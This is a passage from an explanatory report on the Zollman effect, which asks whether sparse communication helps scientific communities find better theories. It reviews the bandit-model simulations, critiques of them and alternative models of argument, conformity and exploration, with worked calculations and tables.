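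If a single link connects one member of each laboratory and only one laboratory stays with B, its linked member keeps using B, and her results eventually convince her counterpart to use it too. The rest of his laboratory sees his results and in time also switches to B. The chance that the whole community fails is then roughly the 5.5% chance that both laboratories give up on B. The figure is approximate because the two linked researchers also see each other's unlucky results.

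An animation by the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg (2021), in *Supplement to Formal Epistemology*, shows the same thing in a single pair of runs. A complete graph and a cycle of six doctors start with identical credences and receive identical evidence. By round 28, everyone in the complete graph has given up on the new treatment. Most of the doctors in the cycle also give up early, but one doctor and her neighbours keep changing their minds. Their credences gradually rise, the doctors next to them start to recover, and by round 587 the whole cycle has correctly concluded that the new treatment is better. One pair of runs can't establish how often this happens, but it does show that a cycle can succeed even after most of its members have abandoned the better treatment.

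Zollman's preference for limited information applies only to networks that remain connected. For finite groups, the most reliable design he found has just enough links for a discovery to reach everyone eventually, and few extra links that could spread a mistake to everyone at once.

### A version with less prior knowledge

Zollman published another version of the model in 2010, partly to drop the 2007 assumptions about what researchers know in advance. He motivated it with the history of research on stomach ulcers.

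In this version, a researcher is uncertain about both options, and either one could have any success rate from 0 to 1. For each option, a *beta distribution* describes how plausible she finds each possible rate. Its two parameters, α and β, work roughly like counts of successes and failures she has already seen. Her best estimate of the option's success rate is α / (α + β). After s successes in n trials, the parameters become α + s and β + n − s. She uses whichever option has the higher estimate.

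Rosenstock and colleagues describe a program that draws the starting parameters at random from between 0 and 4 and runs each simulation for 10,000 rounds. An initial opinion therefore counts for at most eight trials, so a single batch of 1,000 outweighs it. Suppose a researcher starts with α = 2 and β = 2 for A, an estimate of 0.5, and with α = 3 and β = 1 for B, an estimate of 0.75. She tries B 1,000 times and gets 485 successes. Her estimate for B falls to 488/1,004, or 0.486, so she switches to A.

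Such a result would be unremarkable, because chance typically moves the success rate in a batch of 1,000 by about 1.6 percentage points, which is 16 times the true difference between the options. Everyone else sees her 485 successes if she works in a complete graph, but only her two neighbours see them if she works in a cycle.

In this version, giving up on B is not necessarily permanent, because trials of A are now informative. An unlucky run with A could push her estimate of A's rate below 0.486 and send her back to B. This becomes less likely the more she uses A, because her estimate settles closer to the true rate.

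The three networks kept the same order of reliability, and among all networks of up to six members, the denser ones again did worse on average. The effect therefore holds without the stricter 2007 assumptions, although Zollman found that the order reverses when researchers start with extremely strong opinions.

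## How hard must the problem be for the effect to appear?

In all of Zollman's simulations described so far, A succeeds 50% of the time and B 50.1%. He did not claim that real choices are this close. In a footnote to the 2007 paper, he wrote that a different gap between the options would change the networks' speed and reliability, but that their ranking would stay the same "for any setting of the parameters".

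### Rerunning the model with easier problems

Rosenstock and colleagues checked this claim in a paper published in 2017. They varied B's success rate from 50.1% to 70%, the batch size from one trial to several thousand, and the community size from 4 to 100 researchers, and ran at least 10,000 simulations for each setting. They concentrated on the cycle and the complete graph because any benefit of sparse communication should show up in a comparison of a very sparse network with the densest possible one.

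With ten researchers and batches of 1,000, the cycle finds the better theory, B, about eight percentage points more often than the complete graph when B succeeds 50.1% of the time. The lead is less than two points at 51%, and no difference was found from 52.5% upwards. The lead disappears because the complete graph improves. When B is clearly better, both networks almost always find it, but the cycle takes longer.

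Larger batches also shrink the lead. With ten researchers and B at 51%, Rosenstock and colleagues varied the batch from 10 trials to 10,000 and found the widest gaps when batches were small. Researchers need about the same total number of trials to make up their minds whatever the batch size, so small batches mean more rounds. In each round they choose again between A and B, and a run of bad luck can make them drop B. A member of a cycle, for example, sees 60 trials a round if batches contain 20 trials, and 300 if they contain 100. If she needs 1,200 trials to make up her mind, that takes 20 rounds in the first case and 4 in the second. (The paper's footnote gives 12 rounds for the larger batches, which does not fit its other figures.)

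In their largest communities, of 100 researchers, the cycle leads by less than one point even at Zollman's original settings, and it has the hundredfold delay described in the previous section.

Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that sparse communication helps only when learning is difficult, meaning that the two options are close, the community is small or the batches are small. They also measured difficulty by the average number of rounds the networks took to agree. The cycle's lead tended to be larger at settings where agreement was slower. They got similar results from a smaller set of runs with Zollman's 2010 model, and from a variant whose agents sometimes deliberately try the option that looks worse.

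### A single measure of difficulty

Two of these factors, B's edge ε and the batch size n, combine into one number. Rosenstock and colleagues do not use such a number, and the calculation is this report's own.

It is easiest to work with the natural logarithm of the odds, or *log-odds*, because multiplying odds then becomes adding log-odds. A credence of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of 0, and a credence of 0.9999 to about 9.2. Each success with B adds ln((0.5 + ε) / (0.5 − ε)) to a researcher's log-odds, and each failure subtracts the same amount. When ε is small, this amount is close to 4ε. An average batch contains 2nε more successes than failures, so it moves her log-odds towards the truth by about:

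**2nε × 4ε = 8nε²**

Chance also moves them, typically by about 4ε√n in either direction. This is the square root of twice the average shift, so it too depends only on 8nε². Two settings with the same value of 8nε² therefore change a researcher's beliefs in nearly the same way, and the networks should do about equally well in both. For example, the value is 0.008 both for batches of 10 with B at 51% and for batches of 1,000 with B at 50.1%. Doubling B's advantage makes the problem easier by as much as quadrupling the batch size.

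The table applies this to ten researchers with batches of 1,000. The fourth column uses the usual standard of statistical significance. If B were no better than A, 2.5% of batches would still meet that standard in B's favour by chance.

| B's success rate | Average shift, 8nε² | Batches with more failures than successes | Batches showing a significant advantage for B | Cycle's lead over the complete graph |
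|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 0.008 | 46% | 3% | About 8 points |
| 51% | 0.8 | 25% | 9% | Under 2 points |
| 52.5% | 5 | 5% | 35% | None found |

Stronger batches protect a researcher even when she works alone. Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.6 that B is better, so her odds against B are 0.67. Her chance of ever giving up B is about 62% in the first row of the table, 28% in the second and 5% in the third. By the earlier argument for a lone learner, if B is better, her odds against it must average 0.67 over all possible histories. When each batch is weak, her odds against B are barely above 1 at the moment she gives up, so a large share of histories can end that way. With strong batches, one bad batch can push her odds far above 1, and they average more than 10 when she gives up, so only a few histories can end that way without raising the overall average above 0.67.

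A problem can be hard in this sense even when one option is much better than the other. If ten surgeons each review their results after every ten operations, and a new technique succeeds 60% of the time while the old one succeeds 50%, each review provides little evidence of the ten-point improvement. Here 8nε² is 8 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.8, the same as for the second row of the table.

People planning a clinical trial commonly want an 80% chance of detecting the improvement they hope for. If they know that the old treatment works half the time, they need about 2/ε² patients, which makes 8nε² about 16, three times the value at which the cycle's lead had vanished. So in this model the network matters when researchers reconsider their choice after each set of results and each set is far too small to settle the question.

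### Why community size is different

The number of researchers also matters, though it does not appear in 8nε². This is partly because no network can succeed more than 100% of the time, so the cycle's lead can never exceed the complete graph's failure rate. At Zollman's original settings, the formula in the previous section gives a failure rate of 29% for 4 researchers, 11% for 10, 5% for 20 and 1% for 100. With 10 researchers, the cycle leads by about 8 percentage points out of a possible 11, but with 100 it could lead by only about 1.

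The lead is also limited in very small communities, because the two networks barely differ. With four researchers, each has two neighbours in the cycle and three in the complete graph. Rosenstock and colleagues noted in a preprint of their paper that, at some settings, the lead grows as the community expands from four to about ten researchers and then shrinks.

Simulations on other networks give similar results. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) reports running the model in batches of ten trials on various networks, including some built from real-world data. The community agreed on the worse option only in isolated cases, all on the complete network and with harder problems. Sparse random networks were usually disconnected, so their separate parts could not correct one another's mistakes.

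### Was Zollman's footnote wrong?

Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the complete graph do better than the cycle. They accept that on easier problems the cycle may still have a lead too small for their simulations to detect, and a rough calculation suggests that it does.

In the third row of the table, the simulations showed no difference between the complete graph and the cycle. In about 10 of every 10,000 runs, all ten researchers start with a credence below 0.5 that B is better, so nobody ever tries B and both networks fail. The complete graph should fail in about seven more runs and the cycle in about three more. That difference of four runs is smaller than the variation expected between two sets of 10,000 runs of the same network.

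The ranking may hold everywhere, as stated in the footnote. Zollman also warned, in both the 2007 and the 2010 papers, against reading much into the size of the differences. But the ranking doesn't justify slowing a community down when the better network succeeds in only four more runs out of 10,000. The new simulations count against him here, because the trade-off he described between speed and reliability disappears when there is no reliability to gain.

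### What advice can such a model support?

The critics' phrase quoted earlier, "a robustly poor recommendation", comes from the abstract of their 2016 preprint. The published 2017 abstract omits it and says only that the findings motivate discussion of whether and how such models can inform real communities. The phrase still circulates, partly because one online index lists the 2017 article with the 2016 abstract.

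In the preprint, Rosenstock and colleagues argued that a community cannot know whether fewer links would help it. It would need to know how many people will end up working on the problem, how large their batches will be, whether some colleagues are biased, and how much better one theory is than the other, which is what the researchers are trying to find out. Even good estimates would not be enough, because nobody can say which quantity in a real laboratory corresponds to ε or n. They added that there is always a better remedy than fewer links, such as larger batches.

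The simulated researchers in Zollman's 2007 model know ε and n from the beginning, so they don't have to estimate how hard their problem is. Real researchers could estimate this from their combined results. If a quarter of the batches favor one theory and the rest favor the other, the problem resembles the one in the second row of the table. But they would have to collect one another's results, which a sparse network prevents.

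The published article makes a more moderate case. Rosenstock and colleagues ask what kind of knowledge the model offers, and start with the familiar idea of a "how-possibly" model, which shows that something could happen. For example, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine had argued that words cannot acquire conventional meanings unless people already share some linguistic convention. Brian Skyrms answered him with models in which signals acquire meaning through simple learning and evolution. One working model is enough to refute a claim of impossibility, whatever its settings, so a model used this way does not need to be robust.

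They think Zollman's model has a different use, and they say he agrees. Nobody needed a proof that communication can sometimes do harm. People read the model as describing something that might well happen in real science, and they have sometimes repeated its conclusion without its conditions. K. Brad Wray, for instance, reported that Zollman had found full communication in a research community to be "sub-optimal", although Zollman had made exceptions, including for cases where the researchers' first estimates are probably close to the truth.

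Rosenstock and colleagues call this kind of model "how-potentially", meaning that it identifies an effect that real communities might show and gives a reason to look for it. They consider that reason strong if the effect survives changes to the model, or if we are fairly sure that the conditions that produce it hold in the world. They think Zollman's effect meets neither condition well, so we should be somewhat less confident that it matters in practice, though they don't want to overstate this.

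Philosophers disagree about how much support robustness gives a result. Rosenstock and colleagues are among those who think a result is better supported when it holds under many changes to a model. A sceptic can reply that many versions of a model may give the same result only because they share an unrealistic assumption. In most of these simulations, for example, researchers never try the option that looks worse.

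The philosophers Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja are more doubtful about the models themselves. In *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models* (2018), they argue that simulations of this type do not yet justify conclusions about actual science, and that calling them "how-possibly" explanations does not help. They see a clear use for such models only after certain kinds of robustness testing. Part of the difficulty is that a model may have several kinds of target. In *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, Šešelja distinguishes phenomena that really occur, real-world possibilities, and mere logical possibilities.

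In the talk slides *Agent-Based Modeling as a Philosophical Method*, Šešelja (2026) values the critics' simulations for a different reason than the critics do. She describes most models of science as "epistemically opaque": they show that one thing could cause another, but we don't know under which conditions it does. Finding those conditions makes the models less opaque. Rosenstock and colleagues found one by running Zollman's model where its result fails, and Šešelja lists difficult inquiry among the result's boundary conditions. The others are that nobody starts with an extreme opinion, researchers always pursue the option they think best, and work on one option reveals nothing about its rival.

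On Šešelja's view, the effect's absence at most settings helps show where to expect it. Rosenstock and colleagues treat the same absence mainly as a reason for doubt, because we don't know which settings real communities resemble. The two positions are compatible, but Šešelja's calls for checking whether the conditions for the effect hold in a particular case, such as one field at one time, while Rosenstock and colleagues' argument is about science in general.

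### Does a small region mean a rare problem?

Rosenstock and colleagues describe the settings with a notable benefit as "a relatively small niche" of those they tried, but the size of that niche depends on the scale used to measure it. With ten researchers and batches of 1,000, they tested edges from 0.001 to 0.2, and the benefit is visible up to about 0.025. That is 12% of the range on an ordinary scale and 61% on a logarithmic scale, where going from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as much as going from 0.01 to 0.1. The model gives no reason to prefer either scale. They also set the lower end of the range partly because simulations with very small edges take a long time to run.

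Researchers also don't face problems drawn at random from such a range. They solve easy problems and move on, while hard ones stay open. Suppose nine out of ten new questions are easy and take a month to settle, and the tenth is hard and takes five years. At any moment, about 87% of the open questions are hard, because each stays open sixty times as long. An effect confined to a tenth of all questions could then occur in most of the questions currently under debate.

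Zollman takes a similar view in his 2025 survey, citing the critics' paper for the point that the value of diversity depends on difficulty. He counts a bandit problem as difficult if the options have nearly equal payoffs or if the payoffs vary a great deal between trials. He no longer presents the benefit as holding at every setting, and he names sparse networks as only one of several ways to maintain disagreement.

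This weakens the inference that the effect is rare because the region is small, but it does not show that the effect is common. A question may stay open because researchers disagree about what counts as success, or because nobody can afford the experiment, and changing the number of links would affect neither. Communities working on an important open question also tend to grow, which reduces the cycle's lead. Finding out how often the conditions hold together would require estimating edges, batch sizes and community sizes for a sample of real disputes, which neither Zollman nor his critics attempted.

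The size of the effect is also a poor guide to how much harm it does. When B's edge is 0.001, a fully connected group of ten is eight percentage points more likely than a cycle to lose B. That means 0.08 × 0.001 fewer successes per trial, or 8 fewer in every 100,000 trials. For the ten surgeons, whose new technique is ten points better, the difference between the networks should be less than two points, but it could mean up to 200 fewer successes in every 100,000 operations.

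## Does the effect survive different models of how scientists learn and argue?

Rosenstock and colleagues mainly changed the numbers in Zollman's model and kept its assumptions about scientists. Its researchers share their raw results, switch as soon as the other theory looks better, never argue, and don't mind disagreeing with their colleagues. Other models drop one or more of these assumptions. In several of them, sparsely connected communities still do better, though often for reasons that have little to do with Zollman's. In others, the best-connected community does best.

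### Scientists who hesitate and argue

*Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction* (Frey and Šešelja, 2018) starts from Zollman's 2010 model and changes three of its simplifications: how it represents the success of a theory, how scientists interact, and how they judge which theory to work on. It also considers scientists who are cautious about switching theories. They may switch only after the rival has looked better for some time, or only if it is clearly ahead. In the four-researcher example, the most optimistic researcher's credence in B fell to 0.46. If she had kept using B until her credence fell below 0.45, she would have tested it again and everyone would have seen the result.

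Different conditions gave "strikingly different results", and Frey and Šešelja conclude that the effect of connectedness depends heavily on context. Their model also seems to lack the permanent failure that is so important in Zollman's. According to Borg, Frey and colleagues (2019), in *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry*, all communities in the model eventually reach the best theory, so networks differ only in how long they take.

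Bandit models also leave out the reasons scientists give one another. Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks*, observe that most simulations of how opinions spread contain no reasons for or against a claim. Borg and colleagues, by contrast, simulate scientists who exchange only arguments.

Their model has three rival theories, each made up of 85 arguments. An argument is a hypothesis together with the study that supports it. A scientist needs 30 days to explore an argument fully, and as she does she discovers further arguments in the same theory and any conflicts with the rivals. An argument in one theory may *attack* an argument in another, for example by exposing a flaw in its method. A theory *defends* an argument if it answers every attack on that argument with a counterattack from one of its own defended arguments.

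In this model, every attack on the best theory has an answer, but scientists have to find it. Until they do, the theory may look worse than its rivals. Scientists therefore go wrong because their knowledge is incomplete, rather than because of unlucky trial results as in Zollman's model.

The scientists work in groups of five. Each group starts on one theory and pools its findings every five days. One representative of each group also exchanges recent findings with representatives of other groups. The network, which is a cycle, a wheel or a complete graph, determines which groups those are. In every scenario, the scientists reached the best theory more often and sooner with the complete graph than with the cycle or the wheel.

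The ranking is probably reversed because of two features of the model. First, a scientist who explores a rival theory also discovers the attacks on it, including those from the best theory, so scientists who abandon the best theory can still get some evidence about it. Second, an answer to an attack on the best theory is a lasting gain, because the full set of arguments contains a reply to every objection to that theory. Wider sharing brings these answers to more people sooner.

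However, the "complete graph" here links every pair of group representatives, not every pair of scientists as in Zollman's model. A community of 70 scientists has 14 groups, with 140 links inside the groups and 91 between their representatives. These 231 links are only a small share of the 2,415 possible, a density of about 0.10, compared with 0.06 for the cycle. Both communities are sparse by Zollman's standards, so the result doesn't show how 70 scientists would do if they were all linked to one another.

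The way scientists compare theories mattered a great deal. Borg and colleagues tried four rules, which can give different results. In their example, a scientist knows three arguments of a small theory, one of them defended, and six arguments of a large theory, three of them defended.

| What the scientist calculates | Better score | Small theory | Large theory | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
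| Defended arguments | Higher | 1 | 3 | Large |
| Undefended arguments | Lower | 2 | 3 | Small |
| Undefended arguments × known arguments | Lower | 6 | 18 | Small |
| Undefended arguments ÷ known arguments | Lower | 0.67 | 0.50 | Large |

Counting defended arguments gave the worst results on all three networks, probably because the count rises as more people work on a theory, so popularity itself makes a theory look better. The last rule, which is closest to Zollman's success rates, did very well when the rivals were much weaker than the best theory. When the rivals were nearly as good, a complete graph using the third rule did better.

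Caution helped only on the complete graph with scientists who counted defended arguments. Elsewhere it made no difference or did harm. Lasting disagreement did not reliably go with success either. Borg and colleagues measured diversity as the share of rounds without a consensus. With the counting rule and strong rivals, success peaked both in runs with almost no disagreement and in runs where disagreement lasted for 70% to 80% of the rounds. They infer that transient diversity is sometimes not the main reason a community succeeds.

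### Scientists who share conclusions without the evidence

Dense networks also do badly in Angere and Olsson's *Publish Late, Publish Rarely!* (2017), but the mechanism is different from Zollman's. Their program, Laputa, simulates 25 researchers who want to know whether a claim, p, is true. From time to time, a researcher gets a result from her own inquiry, and she may tell her contacts "p" or "not p", but she cannot pass on the evidence itself. She estimates how reliable each of her sources is, including her own inquiry, and trusts a source less when it contradicts what she already believes.

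In Angere and Olsson's model, the average credence in the truth rose about five times as much over 25 steps with no communication as with full communication. This held whether the researchers' own inquiries were only slightly better than chance or highly accurate.

In Laputa, researchers keep collecting evidence whatever they believe. The harm comes largely from repetition. Suppose Ben thinks that Ann is right two times out of three, and his credence in p is 0.5. Each time Ann says "p", his odds at least double. If she says it four times after a single experiment, he treats that experiment as if it were four, and his odds rise at least sixteenfold, to a credence of 0.94 or more. In a dense network, researchers in an early majority for the wrong answer can repeat it to everyone in this way.

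A researcher may then stop trusting her own correct results. In an example from Angere and Olsson, a researcher starts with a credence of about 0.14 in p, which is true, and her inquiry then gives the right answer every time. If her trust in her inquiry is firm, she comes to believe p. If it is equally high but easily shaken, she decides that her inquiry is wrong more often than right, counts each result as evidence against p, and becomes more and more certain that p is false.

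They then barred researchers from repeating a claim to a colleague unless their own inquiry had supported it again since the last time. Under this rule, adding links never lowered the average credence in the truth, and dense communities improved faster. The benefit was greatest when researchers spoke only if they were almost certain. But a majority vote was still most accurate when the group communicated rarely or not at all, because communication makes the voters' errors less independent.

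Angere and Olsson take this as a reason for scientists to publish later and less often. This advice suits a field where papers mostly repeat conclusions better than one where each paper reports new data, because papers that report new data already follow the rule against repetition. Their results therefore support limiting what people repeat more strongly than they support limiting how many colleagues people hear from.

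*Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) distinguishes between sharing what a theory predicts and sharing how strongly one favours it over its rivals. A scientist can do either without sharing her data. The paper compares *pluralist* agents, who keep track of several theories at once, with *monist* agents, who have only one set of estimates.

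Their example is the eighteenth-century dispute over burning. The phlogiston theory predicts that burning materials lose mass because they release a substance called phlogiston, while the oxygen theory predicts that they gain mass because they take up oxygen. In one simulation, 24 agents see evidence of mass loss for 80 rounds and evidence of mass gain after that. Once the evidence changes, four agents see everything clearly, while the other 20 give almost no weight to their observations of mass and gas uptake.

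The 20 poorly informed agents became nearly certain of the oxygen theory within the simulation's 600 rounds only when agents shared their support for the theories. When agents shared only predictions, the poorly informed agents moved towards the oxygen theory even more slowly than with no communication. A likely reason is that reports from better-informed colleagues also adjusted the phlogiston theory's predictions, so that this theory began to predict a gain in mass and the new observations counted less against it. Those reports did make the poorly informed agents' predictions slightly more accurate. Sharing both support and predictions worked best for them.

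In another simulation, one group of agents saw only how much gas the burning material absorbed, and the other saw only the change in its mass. The two groups exchanged predictions throughout but came to favour opposite theories. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both came to favour oxygen.

Repetition is less dangerous here than in Laputa. Each round, agents move their support slightly towards the group's average, so they need new observations to go beyond the most extreme view in the group, however often they hear the same view.

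Hallgren and colleagues also compared four networks. Support for oxygen spread faster on the complete graph, and on a wheel with a well-informed agent at the hub, than on a network of two loosely connected communities. On the cycle, support was still rising when the simulation ended. These results do not count against Zollman's, because the agents do not choose their experiments. Evidence about both theories keeps arriving whichever one they prefer, so a sparse network isn't needed to keep both under test and only slows the spread of evidence. Hallgren and colleagues describe modeling the choice of experiments as a natural next step.

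Hallgren and colleagues tentatively answer no to the question in their title. Their simulations show that a model must represent beliefs about theories and beliefs about predictions separately to capture this difference in what scientists share. They acknowledge that the simulations don't establish that communities of pluralists make more discoveries.

### Scientists who want to fit in

A doctor may believe that a new treatment is better and still avoid using it in front of sceptical colleagues. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, added this motive to Zollman's 2010 model. Their researchers share complete results, as his do, but they also gain something for each neighbour who makes the same choice and lose something for each who doesn't. A number k sets the strength of this preference. A researcher uses B only if:

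expected success of B − expected success of A > 2k × (neighbours using A − neighbours using B)

When k is 0, this is Zollman's rule. In the main simulations, B succeeds 55% of the time and A 50%, so the true difference is 0.05. If k is 0.1, a single extra neighbour using A raises the right-hand side to 0.2, so even a researcher who knows the true success rates will use A.

Weatherall and O'Connor ran this model on random connected networks of ten researchers, with batches of five trials. Without conformity, 96% of the communities ended up using B, the better option. With the strength of conformity, k, at 0.1, only 55% did. When conformity is very strong, the researchers mainly try to match one another, so their choice depends little on which option is better. With five options, one of them better than the rest, communities with k at 0.5 found the better one 19% of the time, about as often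 as they would by picking at random.

The network also matters much more when researchers want to conform. When k was close to 0, the cycle, the wheel and the complete graph differed only slightly, with the complete graph a little behind because of the Zollman effect. When k was 0.1, the cycle reached the better option 87% of the time and the wheel only 57%.

The formula explains much of the cycle's advantage. A researcher on the border between A-users and B-users in a cycle has one neighbour of each kind, so the right-hand side is zero and she can act on her evidence. If she prefers B, the border moves and the next researcher is in the same position. An even split is impossible in a complete graph of ten, where everyone has nine neighbours, and on the rim of the wheel, where each researcher has three, because both numbers are odd. Weatherall and O'Connor emphasise the hub, which has the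 most influence on others but is also under the most pressure from them.

Conformity also changes what happens to two tightly knit groups joined by a single link. In Zollman's model, that link allows a group that still uses B to win back a group that has abandoned it. But suppose scientists conform, each group has five members and k is 0.1. The linked member of the group using A has four neighbours who use A and one who uses B, so B would have to look better by 0.6 before she switched. She learns from her contact that B is better but goes on using A, so the others in her group never see a trial of B. When conformity was strong enough, 25% to 50% of the simulations on networks like this ended with the two groups permanently using different options.

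Conformity can help when researchers cannot share evidence. In an earlier model of Zollman's, each person receives one piece of private evidence, states an opinion, and then adopts the majority opinion among her neighbours. Copying the majority pools evidence that would otherwise stay private. The researchers in Weatherall and O'Connor's model already see their neighbours' results and can collect more, so they have little to gain from copying. Conformity improved the outcome for one network, the complete graph, if researchers sometimes ignored social pressure and acted on their own beliefs. Conformity then made minority opinions last longer.

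Weatherall and O'Connor consider the general harm from conformity robust because it appeared at nearly all their settings and in a related model by Aydin Mohseni and Cole Williams. They are more cautious about the differences between networks, which they say might occur in real communities.

### Searching among many possible solutions

In all these models, scientists choose from a short list of options. But engineers designing a machine, or scientists developing a method, face a very large number of possible designs and can improve the one they have by small changes. Modellers represent this as a landscape in which each location is a possible solution and its height is how well that solution works. A *rugged landscape* has many peaks of different heights, so someone who makes only small improvements may get stuck on a low one.

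David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated this kind of search in 2007. Their agents copy a neighbour who is doing better, and otherwise try a small change of their own. In the passage quoted by Angere and Olsson, they report that the slowest network, which had the longest chains between members, did best in the long run. Over a short period, more communication generally gave better results.

In an invented example, Ann is low on the slope of a peak of height 100, and her solution scores 40. Ben is near the top of a lower peak of height 60 and scores 50. If Ann can see Ben's score, she copies him, and both end up at 60. If she can't, she keeps climbing towards 100, and the others can copy her later.

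As in Zollman's model, the group abandons a promising line because everyone sees the same discouraging comparison. But this happens without bad luck, since the scores are accurate and Ben's solution is better at the time. Patrick Grim and colleagues (2013) also simulated researchers searching a landscape. When the highest peak was hard to find, less connected communities found it more often but took longer to agree.

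In 2016, Daniel Barkoczi and Mirta Galesic showed that changing the copying rule can reverse this result. Sparse networks did better when agents copied the most successful agent they could see, but well-connected networks did better when agents copied the most common solution among their contacts. A new solution spreads slowly under the second rule because nobody copies it until several agents use it. Different solutions therefore survive longer even in a dense network, and extra links probably help good ones become common.

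This result is compatible with Weatherall and O'Connor's finding that conformists do badly on dense networks, because the two models treat conformity differently. Barkoczi and Galesic's agents adopt the most common solution only if it scores higher than their own, and otherwise they experiment. Weatherall and O'Connor's researchers may knowingly choose the worse option to fit in. Copying the majority is safer when each person still checks whether the copied solution works better.

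### What decides which network wins

| Model | What scientists share | Does evidence about the better option keep arriving if they abandon it? | Network that does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zollman | Results of trials | No | Sparse, on hard problems |
| Borg and colleagues | Arguments and attacks | Partly | Complete |
| Angere and Olsson | "p" or "not p" | Yes | No links; dense for average credence if researchers can't repeat old claims |
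| Hallgren and colleagues | Predictions, support for theories, or both | Yes | Complete graph and wheel are the fastest |
| Weatherall and O'Connor | Results of trials, with pressure to conform | No | Cycle |
| Lazer and Friedman; Barkoczi and Galesic | Solutions and their scores | No | Sparse when agents copy the best; dense when they copy the most common |

Dense networks tend to make scientists' opinions or choices more alike, including their mistaken ones, although in Laputa a moderate number of links leaves opinions more divided than no links. Whether a shared mistake does lasting harm depends on whether the community can still correct it. Zollman's researchers can't because they no longer test B, and searchers who have all moved to a lower peak are in a similar position. Laputa's researchers still receive evidence but may have learned to distrust it, while some conformists have the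 right belief but don't act on it.

When scientists can correct their shared mistakes, links between them mostly speed up the correction. This is true of Hallgren and colleagues' model and largely true of Borg and colleagues' argumentation model. Borg and colleagues stop each run when scientists have fully explored one theory, but in a later version that continues past this point, everyone eventually reaches the best theory.

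The remedies also differ from model to model. Barring repeated claims helps in Laputa but would not help Zollman's researchers, who never count a result twice. Sharing support for a theory helps Hallgren and colleagues' poorly informed agents, but in Zollman's model it would give researchers another reason to abandon B together. Weatherall and O'Connor's researchers need less social pressure, even if they still see all the same results.

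It is hard to choose between these models for a real field. In *Some lessons from simulations of scientific disagreements*, Šešelja argues that they give different advice, and that no one has yet established which kind of inquiry each model represents. To match a model to a particular dispute, one would have to find out what the scientists share with each other and whether an abandoned theory still gets tested in the course of other work.

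## Can stubborn or exploring scientists replace sparse communication?

In Zollman's model, a sparse network helps because somebody goes on testing B after others have given up on it. A community could get the same protection without hiding results from anyone if some members were slow to change their minds or sometimes tested the option they thought was worse. Modellers have tried both, along with several stranger substitutes. Most work, but nearly all delay agreement, and some can prevent it permanently.

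### Strong opinions at the start

In the 2010 version of his model, Zollman made researchers stubborn by changing their starting beliefs. He had first drawn the two parameters of each beta distribution, the imaginary successes and failures, from between 0 and 4, but then raised the upper limit into the thousands. A researcher who starts with 3,000 imaginary successes and 2,000 imaginary failures for B estimates B's success rate at 0.6. If she then gets 485 successes in 1,000 trials, her estimate falls only to 0.58. Under the original limit, the same batch could make her switch to A.

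With seven researchers, the cycle remained the most reliable network when the upper limit was 1,000. At about 3,000, the cycle, the wheel and the complete graph were almost equally reliable, but slightly less reliable than the cycle had been with weak opinions. At much higher limits, the complete graph was by far the most reliable. Its members no longer dropped B after a few bad batches, and they could still use everyone's results to settle the question. The cycle and the wheel got worse because their members saw too few results to overcome such strong opinions.

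Suppose Ann starts with 4,000 imaginary successes and 6,000 imaginary failures for B, an estimate of 0.4. In this version of the model, B really succeeds 50% of the time and A 49.9%. Even if Ann already knew A's rate exactly, she would need to see about 990 batches of B before her estimate of B rose above it. That takes about 330 rounds in a complete graph where three colleagues use B, and about 990 in a cycle where one neighbour does. If neither neighbour uses B, she learns nothing about it until one of them has gone through the same process and switched to B.

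Zollman counted a community that had not agreed after 10,000 rounds as a failure, and the extra failures of the sparse networks were of this kind. Those communities might have agreed eventually, but 10,000 rounds means ten million trials per researcher, which he already considered extreme. Strong opinions and sparse communication are therefore alternatives, since either can make a disagreement last long enough, but combining them prolongs it too much.

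Stubbornness also protects B only if some of the stubborn people favour it. Zollman drew the strong opinions at random, so a group of seven usually included someone who favoured B. In a field where long experience has made everyone confident in the established treatment and doubtful about the new one, strong opinions would stop anyone from trying B.

### Testing the option that looks worse

Exploring researchers don't need to believe in B to test it. *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature* (Kummerfeld and Zollman, 2016) simulates eight researchers choosing between a safe option that always yields 0 and a risky one that yields 1 on average but varies widely, with a standard deviation of 9. Each researcher usually picks the option with the higher average payoff in the results she has seen, but with a fixed probability, the exploration rate, she tries the other. The measure of success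 is the average payoff over all researchers and rounds, so it reflects payoffs lost through delay as well as the final choice.

When the exploration rate was low, the cycle did better than the complete graph, as in Zollman's earlier models, but at high rates the complete graph did better. This is because exploration keeps producing evidence whatever the researchers believe. Suppose all eight have come to prefer the safe option. At an exploration rate of 0.05, there is a 34% chance that at least one of them tries the risky option in a given round. At 0.35, the chance is 97%, so new evidence arrives almost every round and the main task is to get it to everybody, which the complete graph does best. A member of a cycle sees only three people's results, including her own, so she would get new evidence in 73% of rounds.

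The complete graph leads at an exploration rate of 0.35, but that rate keeps the average payoff low. Even after everyone has learned that the risky option is better, they still choose the safe one 35% of the time, so their average payoff can't be much above 0.65. At a rate of 0.05, a group that has learned the truth earns about 0.95. Decision theorists avoid this trade-off by lowering the exploration rate over time, so that a learner explores a lot at first and hardly at all once the evidence is strong.

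Individuals have little reason to choose the exploration rate that would be best for the group. Bolton and Harris studied this free-riding problem, which should be worst on a complete graph, where each researcher can learn from all the others' experiments. The networks that gain most from exploration are thus the ones whose members have the most reason to leave it to others. Kummerfeld and Zollman use this result to argue against the common view that science works best when institutions leave scientists alone. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) reports their suggestion that funding bodies and prize-giving agencies could encourage the exploration that individuals avoid.

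Incentives may not be the only obstacle. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (O'Connor, 2018) explores whether risky research dies out through a kind of selection, because of how research groups form, grow and dissolve. If so, a field could become more cautious over the years without any of its members deciding to be.

### More evidence instead of less sharing

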